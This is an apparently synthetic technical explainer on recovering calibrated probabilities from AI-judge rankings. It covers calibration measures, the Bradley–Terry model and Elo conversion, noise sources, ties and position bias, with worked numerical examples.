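# Recovering calibrated probabilities from rankings produced by AI judges

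## What an AI judge's ranking says, and what a calibrated probability adds

An AI judge is a language model used to assess work, most often the output of other language models. It might pick the better of two chatbot answers or grade a summary for accuracy. Developers use judges to compare systems, choose training data and select one answer from many samples, because human raters are slow and expensive. Reward models are closely related. Developers train them on human preferences to give an answer a numerical score, usually without an explanation.

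Judges work in three formats, which *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes for both prompted models and reward models. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one item at a time, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two items and picks the better one or declares a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks a whole set from best to worst. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links the pairwise format to collecting preferences, and the pointwise format to tasks that need an absolute judgement, such as grading a student's proof. The pointwise and pairwise formats can also produce rankings. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains how, by sorting pointwise scores or by combining pairwise verdicts through voting or a tournament.

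People often collect only the order, because a judge that ranks a list returns nothing else. Even when a judge gives scores, people tend to keep the order and drop the numbers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to build a training set, which is to score every candidate, keep the top fraction and train on what is left. They also found that the scores were coarse. When they asked three judges to score 15,406 answers from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 74.7% and 99.6% of each judge's scores were multiples of five. By their calculation, the scale was equivalent to one with about 7 to 12 equally used levels. The overall level of the scores is also unreliable. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audited 33 judge configurations on workplace tasks and found that the share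 of answers rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for workers with experience of the job.

A ranking is enough to pick the best of the available answers, but not to decide whether that answer is good enough to send or whether it is worth paying a person to check it first. Those decisions need the probability of a specific event.

### Preferred, correct, or best of the list

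Suppose a judge ranks answer A above answer B. We might want to know the chance that people would prefer A to B, the chance that A is correct (or acceptable by some standard), or the chance that A is the best answer in its list. These are different events, and their probabilities add up differently. If ties are impossible, the chance that people prefer A to B and the chance that they prefer B to A sum to one. The chances of being best sum to one over the whole list. The chances of being correct have no fixed sum, because all the answers may be right or all may be wrong.

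The preferred answer is not always the correct one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that crowd preference is a poor guide to correctness on hard questions, because hurried raters prefer answers that are longer or merely sound plausible. So they built a test without raters by sampling several answers to each question from one strong model, checking them automatically, and keeping questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. This gave 350 pairs, each with one objectively correct answer and little difference in style.

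Two years later, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested current judges on these JudgeBench pairs and on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which mostly covers ordinary preferences but isn't a pure test of them because its labels have mixed origins. GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a cheap judge that returns label probabilities and no text, both scored 92.5% on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1% and JEV 78.6%, so anyone who had validated JEV on RewardBench alone would have badly overestimated how well it judges correctness.

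Picking the best answer from a list is harder still. In a small sample of 100 four-way choices, JEV picked the right answer 73% of the time and GPT-6 75%. Some drop from the pairwise tests is expected, because the judge has to rank the right answer above three others and a random guess is right only one time in four. But the two tests used different items, which may also have affected the size of the drop.

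A probability that "people would prefer A" means little unless it specifies which people. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used one judge to score 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Across four qualities such as coherence and relevance, the judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. The crowdworkers were not simply careless, because each of them predicted the rest of the crowd quite well (about 0.62). Nor was the judge unusually weak, since the experts predicted the crowd no better than it did. The two panels were measuring different things, but the study cannot explain why. It covers only one dataset, and the panels followed somewhat different procedures.

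Sometimes the reference label is a single user's vote. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all disagreed with the user's vote on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if they had disagreed independently. The judges could share a bias, or users could sometimes have voted for the answer most readers would think worse. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

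### Calibration and how to measure it

Once the event is fixed, calibration has a simple definition. Write $Y=1$ if the event happens and $Y=0$ if not. A set of stated probabilities is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that occurs. Of the answers given a 0.8 chance of being correct, about 80% should be correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that this is a fact about a judge on a particular population of cases, so it can fail when the task changes. (Usage varies. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for one, uses "calibration" for whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly, which is a separate property, discrimination.)

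Suppose a judge gives ten answers a 0.9 chance of being correct and another ten a 0.6 chance. Seven of the first group and five of the second turn out to be correct.

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis against the observed share on the vertical axis. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. This judge's points, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), are both below the diagonal, so it is overconfident. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes overconfidence as the usual failing of language-model judges. In practice, stated probabilities take many values, so analysts group them into bins before plotting. When Li and colleagues binned JEV's confidence in its own verdicts, JEV was right on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where its confidence was 1, and on 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6.

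Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean stated probability}_k - \text{observed share}_k\,\bigr|$$

Here the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15. ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and it is noisy and biased when there are few cases per bin, so Afrin and Shihab treat it as secondary and lead with two measures that need no bins.

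The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct answer stated at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one costs 0.81. Over the twenty answers the average is 0.255. Log loss replaces the square with a logarithm:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

Under log loss, the same correct answer scores 0.105 and the wrong one 2.303, for an average of 0.739. Lower is better on both measures. In practice, they differ in how they treat confident mistakes, because the Brier score can't exceed 1 per case and log loss has no upper limit. A wrong answer stated at 0.99 gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.999, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9.

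Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster who believes the chance is $q$ gets the best expected score by stating $q$. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p=q$. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score for this reason to grade frontier models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, and two models scored better than the human tester. Accuracy lacks this property because it scores only the predicted winner, so a forecaster does best by naming the same winner whether the chance is 0.51 or 0.99.

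By these measures, calibration depends heavily on the event. Li and colleagues report nearly equal Brier scores for JEV and GPT-6 on RewardBench (0.113 and 0.115) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.297 and 0.095). They use a multiclass Brier score, which sums the error over every label, so with two labels their figures are double those of the formula above. They also tried to correct JEV's probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by a fitted constant $T$. The best $T$ was 0.65 on RewardBench, 2.15 on JudgeBench and 4.45 on HaluEval, a test of whether the evidence supports an answer. These corrections would change a stated 0.9 to 0.97, 0.74 and 0.62. The exact constants are unreliable, since they came from small samples and two of the three made log loss worse on new data. But there is no sign that a single correction would work for all three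 events.

### Calibrated and useless

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Twelve of the twenty answers in the example were correct, so a judge that reads nothing and states 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated on them. But it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher numbers to the cases where the event happens. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, on which a coin flip scores 0.5. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

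| Probabilities stated | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original judge) | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.739 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (the same judge, corrected) | 0 | 0.230 | 0.652 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for all twenty answers | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |

The original judge separates the groups and the constant does not, yet the judge has a worse Brier score. Its overconfidence adds 0.025 to the score (the average squared distance from the diagonal), while separating the groups subtracts only 0.010. Correcting the judge's two numbers removes the penalty and keeps the benefit. ECE is the same for the corrected judge and the constant, which is a good reason never to report it alone.

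Lyu and Thompson calibrated their judges to predict whether a worker would accept an answer. The calibrated judges' overall acceptance rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the workers', but a constant fitted to the same labels did about as well without any input from a judge.

The corrected row also shows that calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing function of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves their order, including ties. In their experiments with eight small open models, temperature scaling cut the average ECE from 0.393 to 0.281 while AUROC stayed at 0.611. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, found a similar pattern with larger judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3. Their best-ranked method cut the typical error against human ratings by about 31%. The median rank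 correlations with the human ratings, pooled over all methods, were 0.494 (Spearman) and 0.450 (Kendall) both before and after calibration.

### Why an order fixes no probability

If a correction can change every probability without touching the order, then the order cannot determine the probabilities. Take five ranked answers and two sets of chances that each is correct:

| Rank | Generous set | Harsh set |
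|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Expected number correct | 3.75 | 0.77 |

Anyone who accepts answers with at least a 50% chance of being right would accept all five under the generous set and none under the harsh one. But the two sets have Spearman and Kendall correlations of 1 with each other, and they correlate equally with any third ranking. They also agree on the top item and on every pairwise comparison. Measures of rank agreement differ in how they treat ties. In an example from Gondara and colleagues, a judge that ties the top two of three items gets 0.67 on one version of Kendall's coefficient and 0.82 on another. But every version uses only the order and the ties, so none can distinguish the generous set from the harsh one.

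The outcomes determine which set of probabilities has the better (lower) Brier score. If the top four answers are correct, the generous set scores 0.10 and the harsh set 0.54. If only the top answer is correct, the generous set scores 0.40 and the harsh set 0.08. AUROC is a perfect 1 for both sets in both cases.

Lyu and Thompson give an example with ratings. A worker scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means acceptable, and a judge scores the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order matches perfectly, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. Their general argument is that replacing every score $x$ in a task by $ax+b$, with $a>0$, leaves the ranking unchanged but can give the scores any average $m$. Setting $b = m - a\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the old average, does this. A bounded scale limits the possible values of $m$, but the ranking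 still doesn't determine the average.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the standard vocabulary for this in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so any increasing relabelling is as good as the original. On an interval scale, equal differences also stand for equal amounts of the thing measured, and the only legitimate relabellings have the form $ax+b$ with $a>0$, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts Stevens's argument that analysts should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate relabelling. On an ordinal scale, relabelling can change which item is at the mean but not which is at the median. Statisticians have disputed the scheme ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to designing statistical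 software around it. One can doubt that scale types should dictate the choice of statistics and still accept that a ranking gives only order. Even an interval scale does not give probabilities, because its zero and unit are arbitrary, whereas a probability of 0.5 has to mean half the time.

The missing information has to come from outside the ranking. One source is noise in the judge's verdicts. If a judge picks A over B in seven of ten repeated comparisons, that suggests a closer contest than if it picks A every time. The Bradley–Terry model converts such counts into strengths on a log-odds scale. The judge's internal probabilities can provide similar information without repeated comparisons. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o score pairs of answers from 1 to 9, and the most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs.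 Using the probability-weighted average of all nine scores broke those ties with 72% accuracy. Some judges, however, have almost no noise to use. JEV changed none of its verdicts across 96 repeated requests. Even when verdicts do vary, a win rate of 0.7 is primarily a forecast of the judge's own next verdict, and it leaves open whether people would agree or whether A is correct.

Score margins can also be converted into probabilities. A four-point lead probably means more than a one-point lead, but someone has to decide how much more. In one of their formats, Gondara and colleagues counted a "strong win" as a win probability of 0.88, because the logistic function of 2 is 0.88. This works well enough for adding up tournament results, but nothing in the method ensures that strong wins prove correct 88% of the time.

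Reference labels tie the numbers to the event, and methods such as isotonic regression use them to fit a map from scores to probabilities. Afrin and Shihab prove that no general method can do without them. Suppose every case in a new task looks the same and gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of the answers are correct. Without labels from the new task, nobody can tell which, so any method must give the same probability either way, and it will be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of the two situations.

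## The Bradley–Terry model: win probabilities from pairwise verdicts

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single number, its strength, and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which item will win a comparison. If $\theta_i$ is the strength of item $i$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal strengths give each item a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The lead is the log-odds of winning. Many papers work with $\gamma_i = e^{\theta_i}$ instead, which turns the formula into $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. An item with twice the $\gamma$ of its opponent wins two times in three.

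The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). It now has two main uses in AI, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Leaderboards use it to rate AI systems from comparisons of their answers to the same prompts. Developers use it to train reward models, adjusting their scores until $\sigma$ of the margin between two answers predicts which one the human raters chose.

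Like a raw win rate, the fitted probability is a forecast about whoever made the comparisons, whether people or a judge.

### Fitting the strengths

Suppose a judge compares three answers, A, B and C, ten times per pair. It picks A over B seven times, B over C seven times, and A over C eight times. That gives A 15 wins, B 10 and C 5.

Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beats $j$. If the verdicts are independent, the probability that the model assigns to all of them together, the likelihood, is

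$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i \neq j} \sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)^{\,w_{ij}}$$

The usual estimate is the set of strengths that makes $L$ as large as possible. No general formula gives the answer directly, but Zermelo's paper already contained a simple way to reach it in steps. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes the procedure as follows, with $W_i$ for the wins of item $i$ and $N_{ij}$ for the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$:

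1. Start with any positive values, such as $\gamma = 1$ for every item.
2. For each item, divide $N_{ij}$ by $\gamma_i+\gamma_j$ for every opponent and add up the results.
3. Divide the item's wins by that sum to get its new $\gamma$:

$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} N_{ij}/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing, apart from a common factor.

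In the example, every sum in the first round is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10, so the new values are 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. In the second round, A's sum is 10/2.5 + 10/2 = 9, and its value rises to 15/9, or 1.67. A's lead over B, which is the natural logarithm of $\gamma_A/\gamma_B$, is 0.41 after the first round, then 0.58, 0.66 and 0.71, and it converges to 0.756. B's lead over C converges to the same number.

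Hunter shows that every round of Zermelo's procedure raises the likelihood and that the procedure reaches the unique best fit whenever one exists, but it can be slow on large problems. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the update and got the same answer much faster. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's version needed about 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's.

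| Pair | Share of verdicts for the first answer | Fitted win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| B against C | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| A against C | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The fit misses all three observed shares slightly because odds multiply along a chain in this model. If A beats B at odds of 7 to 3 and B beats C at the same odds, then A should beat C at 49 to 9, or 84% of the time. The judge picked A over C only 80% of the time, so the fit spreads the error across the three pairs. It does reproduce each item's total wins. A's expected wins are 6.8 against B and 8.2 against C, which add up to the 15 it won.

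Once the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the fitted strengths depend only on these totals. Suppose the judge had instead picked A over B eight times, B over C eight times and A over C seven times. The totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, so the fitted strengths would be the same, but the model would fit the verdicts less well. It is therefore worth checking the fitted probabilities against the observed shares before relying on them.

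With twelve systems, the Bradley–Terry model describes the win probabilities for all 66 pairs using 11 independent gaps in strength. This lets it predict a comparison that nobody has run, provided the judge's preferences roughly follow one overall ordering and the odds roughly multiply, so that the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The model cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

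### Conversion to Elo points

Leaderboards often report strengths in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. Multiplying a gap in strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to points. A's lead of 0.756 over B becomes about 131 points, and its lead over C about 263. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this conversion for a leaderboard of AI systems that analyse data. People submitted their own tasks and voted for one of two unlabelled analyses. After 2,038 votes on 12 systems, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, almost the same gap as between A and B in the example. Opus would be expected to win 68% of votes between the two. The 95% interval for the lead was 73 to 196 points, which corresponds to a win probability between 0.60 and 0.76.

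The conversion adds no information. The average rating is also arbitrary. Sun and colleagues set it to 1,500, but any other number would have given the same predictions.

### Differences without a level

The overall level of the strengths is arbitrary in the Bradley–Terry model because adding 5 to every strength leaves every difference, and so every win probability, unchanged. The verdicts can therefore determine only the differences between strengths, and analysts choose the level by convention. If the strengths are set to average zero, the three answers get 0.756, 0 and −0.756. If C is fixed at zero, they get 1.513, 0.756 and 0.

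Newman points out that under the first convention, $e^{\theta}$ is the odds of beating an average item, which are 2.13 for A. The average is over the items in the fit, so if a developer adds a very weak fourth answer and fits again, A's strength goes up although A has not changed.

One solution is to keep the comparison group fixed. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of Japanese–English translation, rates each new system separately against a frozen set of anchor systems and reuses the old verdicts among the anchors, so a new system's rating doesn't depend on which other new systems have entered. Its scores, from 0 to 10, are still relative to the anchors and are not absolute grades.

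A developer can't tell from the strengths whether an answer is good enough to use, whichever convention is chosen. Three excellent answers can produce the same verdicts and strengths as three terrible ones. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) raises this problem for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. These models' scores indicate which answer people are likely to prefer, but they don't provide a trustworthy threshold for accepting one.

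### When no finite fit exists

Even the differences sometimes cannot be estimated. L. R. Ford gave the exact condition in 1957, and Hunter restates it: for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. The condition fails if, for some split, the two groups were never compared or one group won every comparison between them.

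Sometimes nobody has compared the two groups. If a judge compares only A with B and C with D, the verdicts don't show how A relates to C. But a judge doesn't have to compare every pair. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of 3,499 statements from US congressional hearings in which people had compared fewer than 1% of the possible pairs. The comparisons linked the statements so thoroughly that one would have to remove 17 of them to split the collection into unconnected groups.

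The other failure occurs when one group wins every comparison against the rest. Suppose A had won all 20 of its comparisons in the example. Raising A's strength always makes 20 straight wins more likely, so the best fit would put A infinitely far ahead. In the actual example, B beat A three times and C beat B three times, which is enough to keep all the gaps finite.

*RankJudge* (2026) encounters this problem when rating judges. It treats each attempt at a test pair as a game, which the judge wins by giving the correct verdict and the test pair wins otherwise. A test pair that every judge gets right has lost all its games. It also provides no information about which judge is better, so the benchmark drops it.

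Dropping items is not always possible, since the undefeated item may be the one that matters most. The alternative is to add information that pulls the strengths towards each other. Sun and colleagues add a ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood. Newman uses a prior that is easier to interpret, equivalent to giving every item two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost.

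Both methods produce finite numbers, but when the verdicts are unanimous the numbers depend heavily on the method and on the amount of data. With Newman's prior and only two items, the fit gives these results for a judge that picks A every time:

| Verdicts, all for A | Gap in strength | Elo points | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 183 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 479 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 4.78 | 830 | 0.99 |

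If the judge is deterministic, repeating a question adds no information after the first verdict. The formula still counts each verdict as new evidence, so the gap keeps growing. A developer could make A look 650 points stronger by asking the same question a hundred times instead of once.

### Where the distances come from

As the table shows, the model relies on the judge's inconsistency to estimate how large a difference is, because a plain verdict records only which item won. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the fit has no finite estimate of the difference.

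In an older account by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each time the judge looks at an item, it perceives the item's true strength plus some random error, and it picks whichever item seems better at that moment. The closer two items are in strength, the more often these errors reverse their order. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, lead exactly to the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed errors lead to the closely related Thurstone–Mosteller model. Both models measure strength in units of the noise, so a judge with half as much noise produces gaps twice as large for the same items.

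The choice between the two models rarely matters for moderate probabilities, but it can matter for rare upsets. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A once in 362 comparisons, while Thurstone–Mosteller predicts once in about 2,000. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, found a similar pattern with AI judges. The probability model made little difference to the final rankings but notably affected the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

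*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that six small AI judges were more consistent when people had rated the two texts further apart. Each judge compared every pair twice, with the order of the texts swapped the second time. On 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. The other judges all showed the same tendency. Nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's reversals favoured the text it saw first, so they came from a bias towards the first text rather than pure chance, but they still carried information about the distances people perceived.

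But some inconsistency is unrelated to how close the items are. Suppose a judge forms a preference as the model describes but then names the wrong winner in 10% of cases, perhaps because it mixes up the labels. A true win probability of 0.68 becomes 0.64, and the strength gap inferred from that pair shrinks by about a fifth. A true win probability of 0.98 becomes 0.88, and the gap shrinks by almost half. These errors therefore compress the top and bottom of the scale much more than the middle. Brocai and Becker argue that this makes reversals on distant pairs more worrying than reversals on close ones. Across their 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the fitted strengths reproduced the human ranking. The correlation for close pairs was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few cases.

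### Three kinds of noise

Suppose eight of ten verdicts on A and B favour A. Fitting the model to this pair alone gives a gap of 1.39. The meaning of that gap depends on what varied between the ten verdicts.

If the analyst asked one judge the same question ten times, the variation comes from the randomness with which a language model picks its words, which the sampling temperature controls. For a one-word verdict, the temperature divides the log-odds. A judge that picks A 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 picks it 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2. Halving the temperature therefore doubles every gap, without any change in the items or in what the judge has learned. At a temperature of zero, the variation should disappear and the gaps become infinite. This is already the case for JEV, the judge whose verdicts never changed on repetition.

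Or A and B may be two AI systems, and the ten verdicts may come from ten different tasks. This is the usual situation on a leaderboard. The judge might be completely certain about every task, in which case the gap measures how widely A wins and not how firmly the judge prefers it. A system that is slightly better on every task would have an infinite lead, and one that is far better on 60% of tasks and slightly worse on the rest would lead by only 0.41. The result also depends on the mix of tasks. If A wins at coding and B wins at poetry, the analyst can produce almost any gap by changing the proportions. (Rewording the judge's instructions is another way to vary the prompt. The gap then reflects how well the preference survives a change of wording.)

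If the verdicts come from ten different judges, the gap measures agreement within the panel, and 0.8 is the chance that a judge drawn at random from it will pick A. That probability may not describe any individual judge, since eight might always pick A and the other two always B. Pooling can also distort the size of the gap. If one judge's gap is 0 and another's is 4, their win probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98. These average to 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05, while the average of the two gaps is 2.

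All three cases produce the same tally and strength. In practice the sources of variation often mix, as when several judges each look at many tasks and answer more than once. The fitted probability then forecasts one more verdict from the same mixture, so a published strength is hard to interpret unless the analyst reports what varied.

### Soft Bradley–Terry

Judges can often supply a probability directly, which saves the trouble of asking repeatedly. Some state one in words. For others, a developer can read the probability that the model assigns to the token "A" and to the token "B" before it picks one. Soft Bradley–Terry uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses. If $p_{ij}$ is the judge's probability that $i$ is better than $j$, the function to maximise is

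$$L_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \prod_{(i,j)} \sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)^{\,p_{ij}}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)\bigr)^{\,1-p_{ij}}$$

A probability of 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a win for $i$ and three-tenths of a win for $j$. If a judge reports 0.7 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.8 for A over C, the soft fit gives a gap of 0.756 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. These are the same gaps as before, from three comparisons instead of thirty. If the judge had only named the more likely winner each time, A would have won both of its comparisons and no finite fit would exist.

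Licht and colleagues used token probabilities in their study of political texts, averaging them over both orders of each pair. They found that pairwise comparisons gave better measurements than asking the judge for a score from 1 to 9, but that a probability-weighted average of the nine scores did better still. The weighted average also needs only one request per text, while comparing every pair of 100 texts means judging 4,950 pairs. Fathullah and Gales roughly halved the number of comparisons needed by picking the ones whose outcome was most uncertain.

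The soft fit treats the judge's confidence as accurate. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Who can we trust?* that if the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly, multiplying all their log-odds by a constant multiplies all the strengths by the same constant. If a judge's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the gaps between strengths will be too. The ranking stays the same, so we can't detect the error from it. Qian and colleagues call this robustness "self-calibration", but it does not ensure that the probabilities match outcomes. The soft fit also still produces infinite gaps if the judge is certain of every verdict. JEV often reports complete certainty, though it is not always right.

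Real judges' probabilities don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A judge might report 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and only 0.6 for A over C, and no set of strengths can match all three. The soft fit has to average such conflicts, which Qian and colleagues argue can amplify noise. Keeping only the direction of each preference can then give a better ranking, as it sometimes did for individual judges in their experiments. That is a reason to prefer plain verdicts when only the order matters. Dropping the probabilities doesn't help estimate the distances between items, because it turns 0.51 and 0.99 into the same win.

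### What a confidence interval covers

With only thirty verdicts in the example, the standard large-sample formula gives A's lead over B a 95% interval of −0.37 to 1.88, or a win probability of 0.41 to 0.87, so the data are compatible with a judge that slightly prefers B. With 100 comparisons per pair and the same win shares, the interval narrows to 0.40 to 1.11, or a win probability of 0.60 to 0.75. Hunter warns against reading the standard errors too literally, because an item always has some chance of winning or losing every comparison, which would make its estimate infinite.

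Many leaderboards use the bootstrap instead. The analyst draws a new set of verdicts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and fits the model again. After hundreds of repetitions, the spread of the results gives the interval. Sun and colleagues used 500 rounds for their leaderboard.

Either way, the interval describes how much the estimated strengths would vary across samples of the same kind. Resampling ten wins out of ten always gives ten wins, so the observed win rate of 100% gets an interval of zero width. Ten verdicts on each of five tasks reveal little about a sixth task, because verdicts on the same task are not independent. To generalise to new tasks, the analyst should resample whole tasks, keeping each task's verdicts together.

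A narrow interval also doesn't show that the judge is right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes an evaluation method that treats a smaller average interval as a sign of a more stable and reliable judge. A smaller interval does suggest stability, but not reliability, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would do very well on this measure if the same system always wrote the longer answers.

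Sun and colleagues tested how well AI judges' verdicts can substitute for people's votes by giving 500 of their comparisons to GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each judge agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while people picked it in 41%. Bradley–Terry models fitted separately to the judges' verdicts and people's votes on such reports would therefore favour different reports, even if both models described their own data accurately.

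When Sun and colleagues fitted a separate model to each judge's verdicts on the 500 comparisons, the resulting leaderboards also differed from the human one, with correlations of only 0.46 to 0.64. Some of this disagreement is sampling error, because a dozen systems are hard to separate with 500 comparisons. More verdicts would reduce that error but would not change the judges' preference for correctness over figures.

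## Ties, answer order, cycles and unequal judges

The basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison has a winner, that the order of the answers doesn't matter, that the judge's preferences fit on a single scale, and that all judges are equally good at telling better answers from worse ones. AI judges violate all four assumptions. These violations often leave the ranking intact, but they distort the win probabilities more easily.

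### Ties

A judge that is allowed to declare ties can do so often, and the rate depends on the wording of the prompt. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as equally good. With three slightly different prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate varied less, from 29% to 33%.

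Forbidding ties can increase position bias, because the judge then needs some other basis for picking a winner. Gemini saw every pair in both orders, but when it had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With a tie option, the counts were 220 and 199. This may not hold for every judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that a tie option made position bias worse in older OpenAI judges.

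Many analysts count a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose that in ten verdicts A wins four, B wins two and four are ties. A then has six points out of ten, and the fitted "win probability" is 0.60, although A won only 40% of the time. The 0.60 is A's expected share of the points, not the probability of a win, a loss or a tie.

The half-win method also makes the gap in strength depend on the tie rate. If a judge favours A by two to one whenever it names a winner, the gap is 0.60 when 12.4% of its verdicts are ties and 0.42 when 37.6% are. Rewording the prompt could therefore change the tie rate enough to shrink the gap by 30%, even if the odds among the decisive verdicts stayed the same.

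In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model by making a tie a third outcome. With $\gamma_i = e^{\theta_i}$ as before, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, give the formulas as

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j+\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}$$

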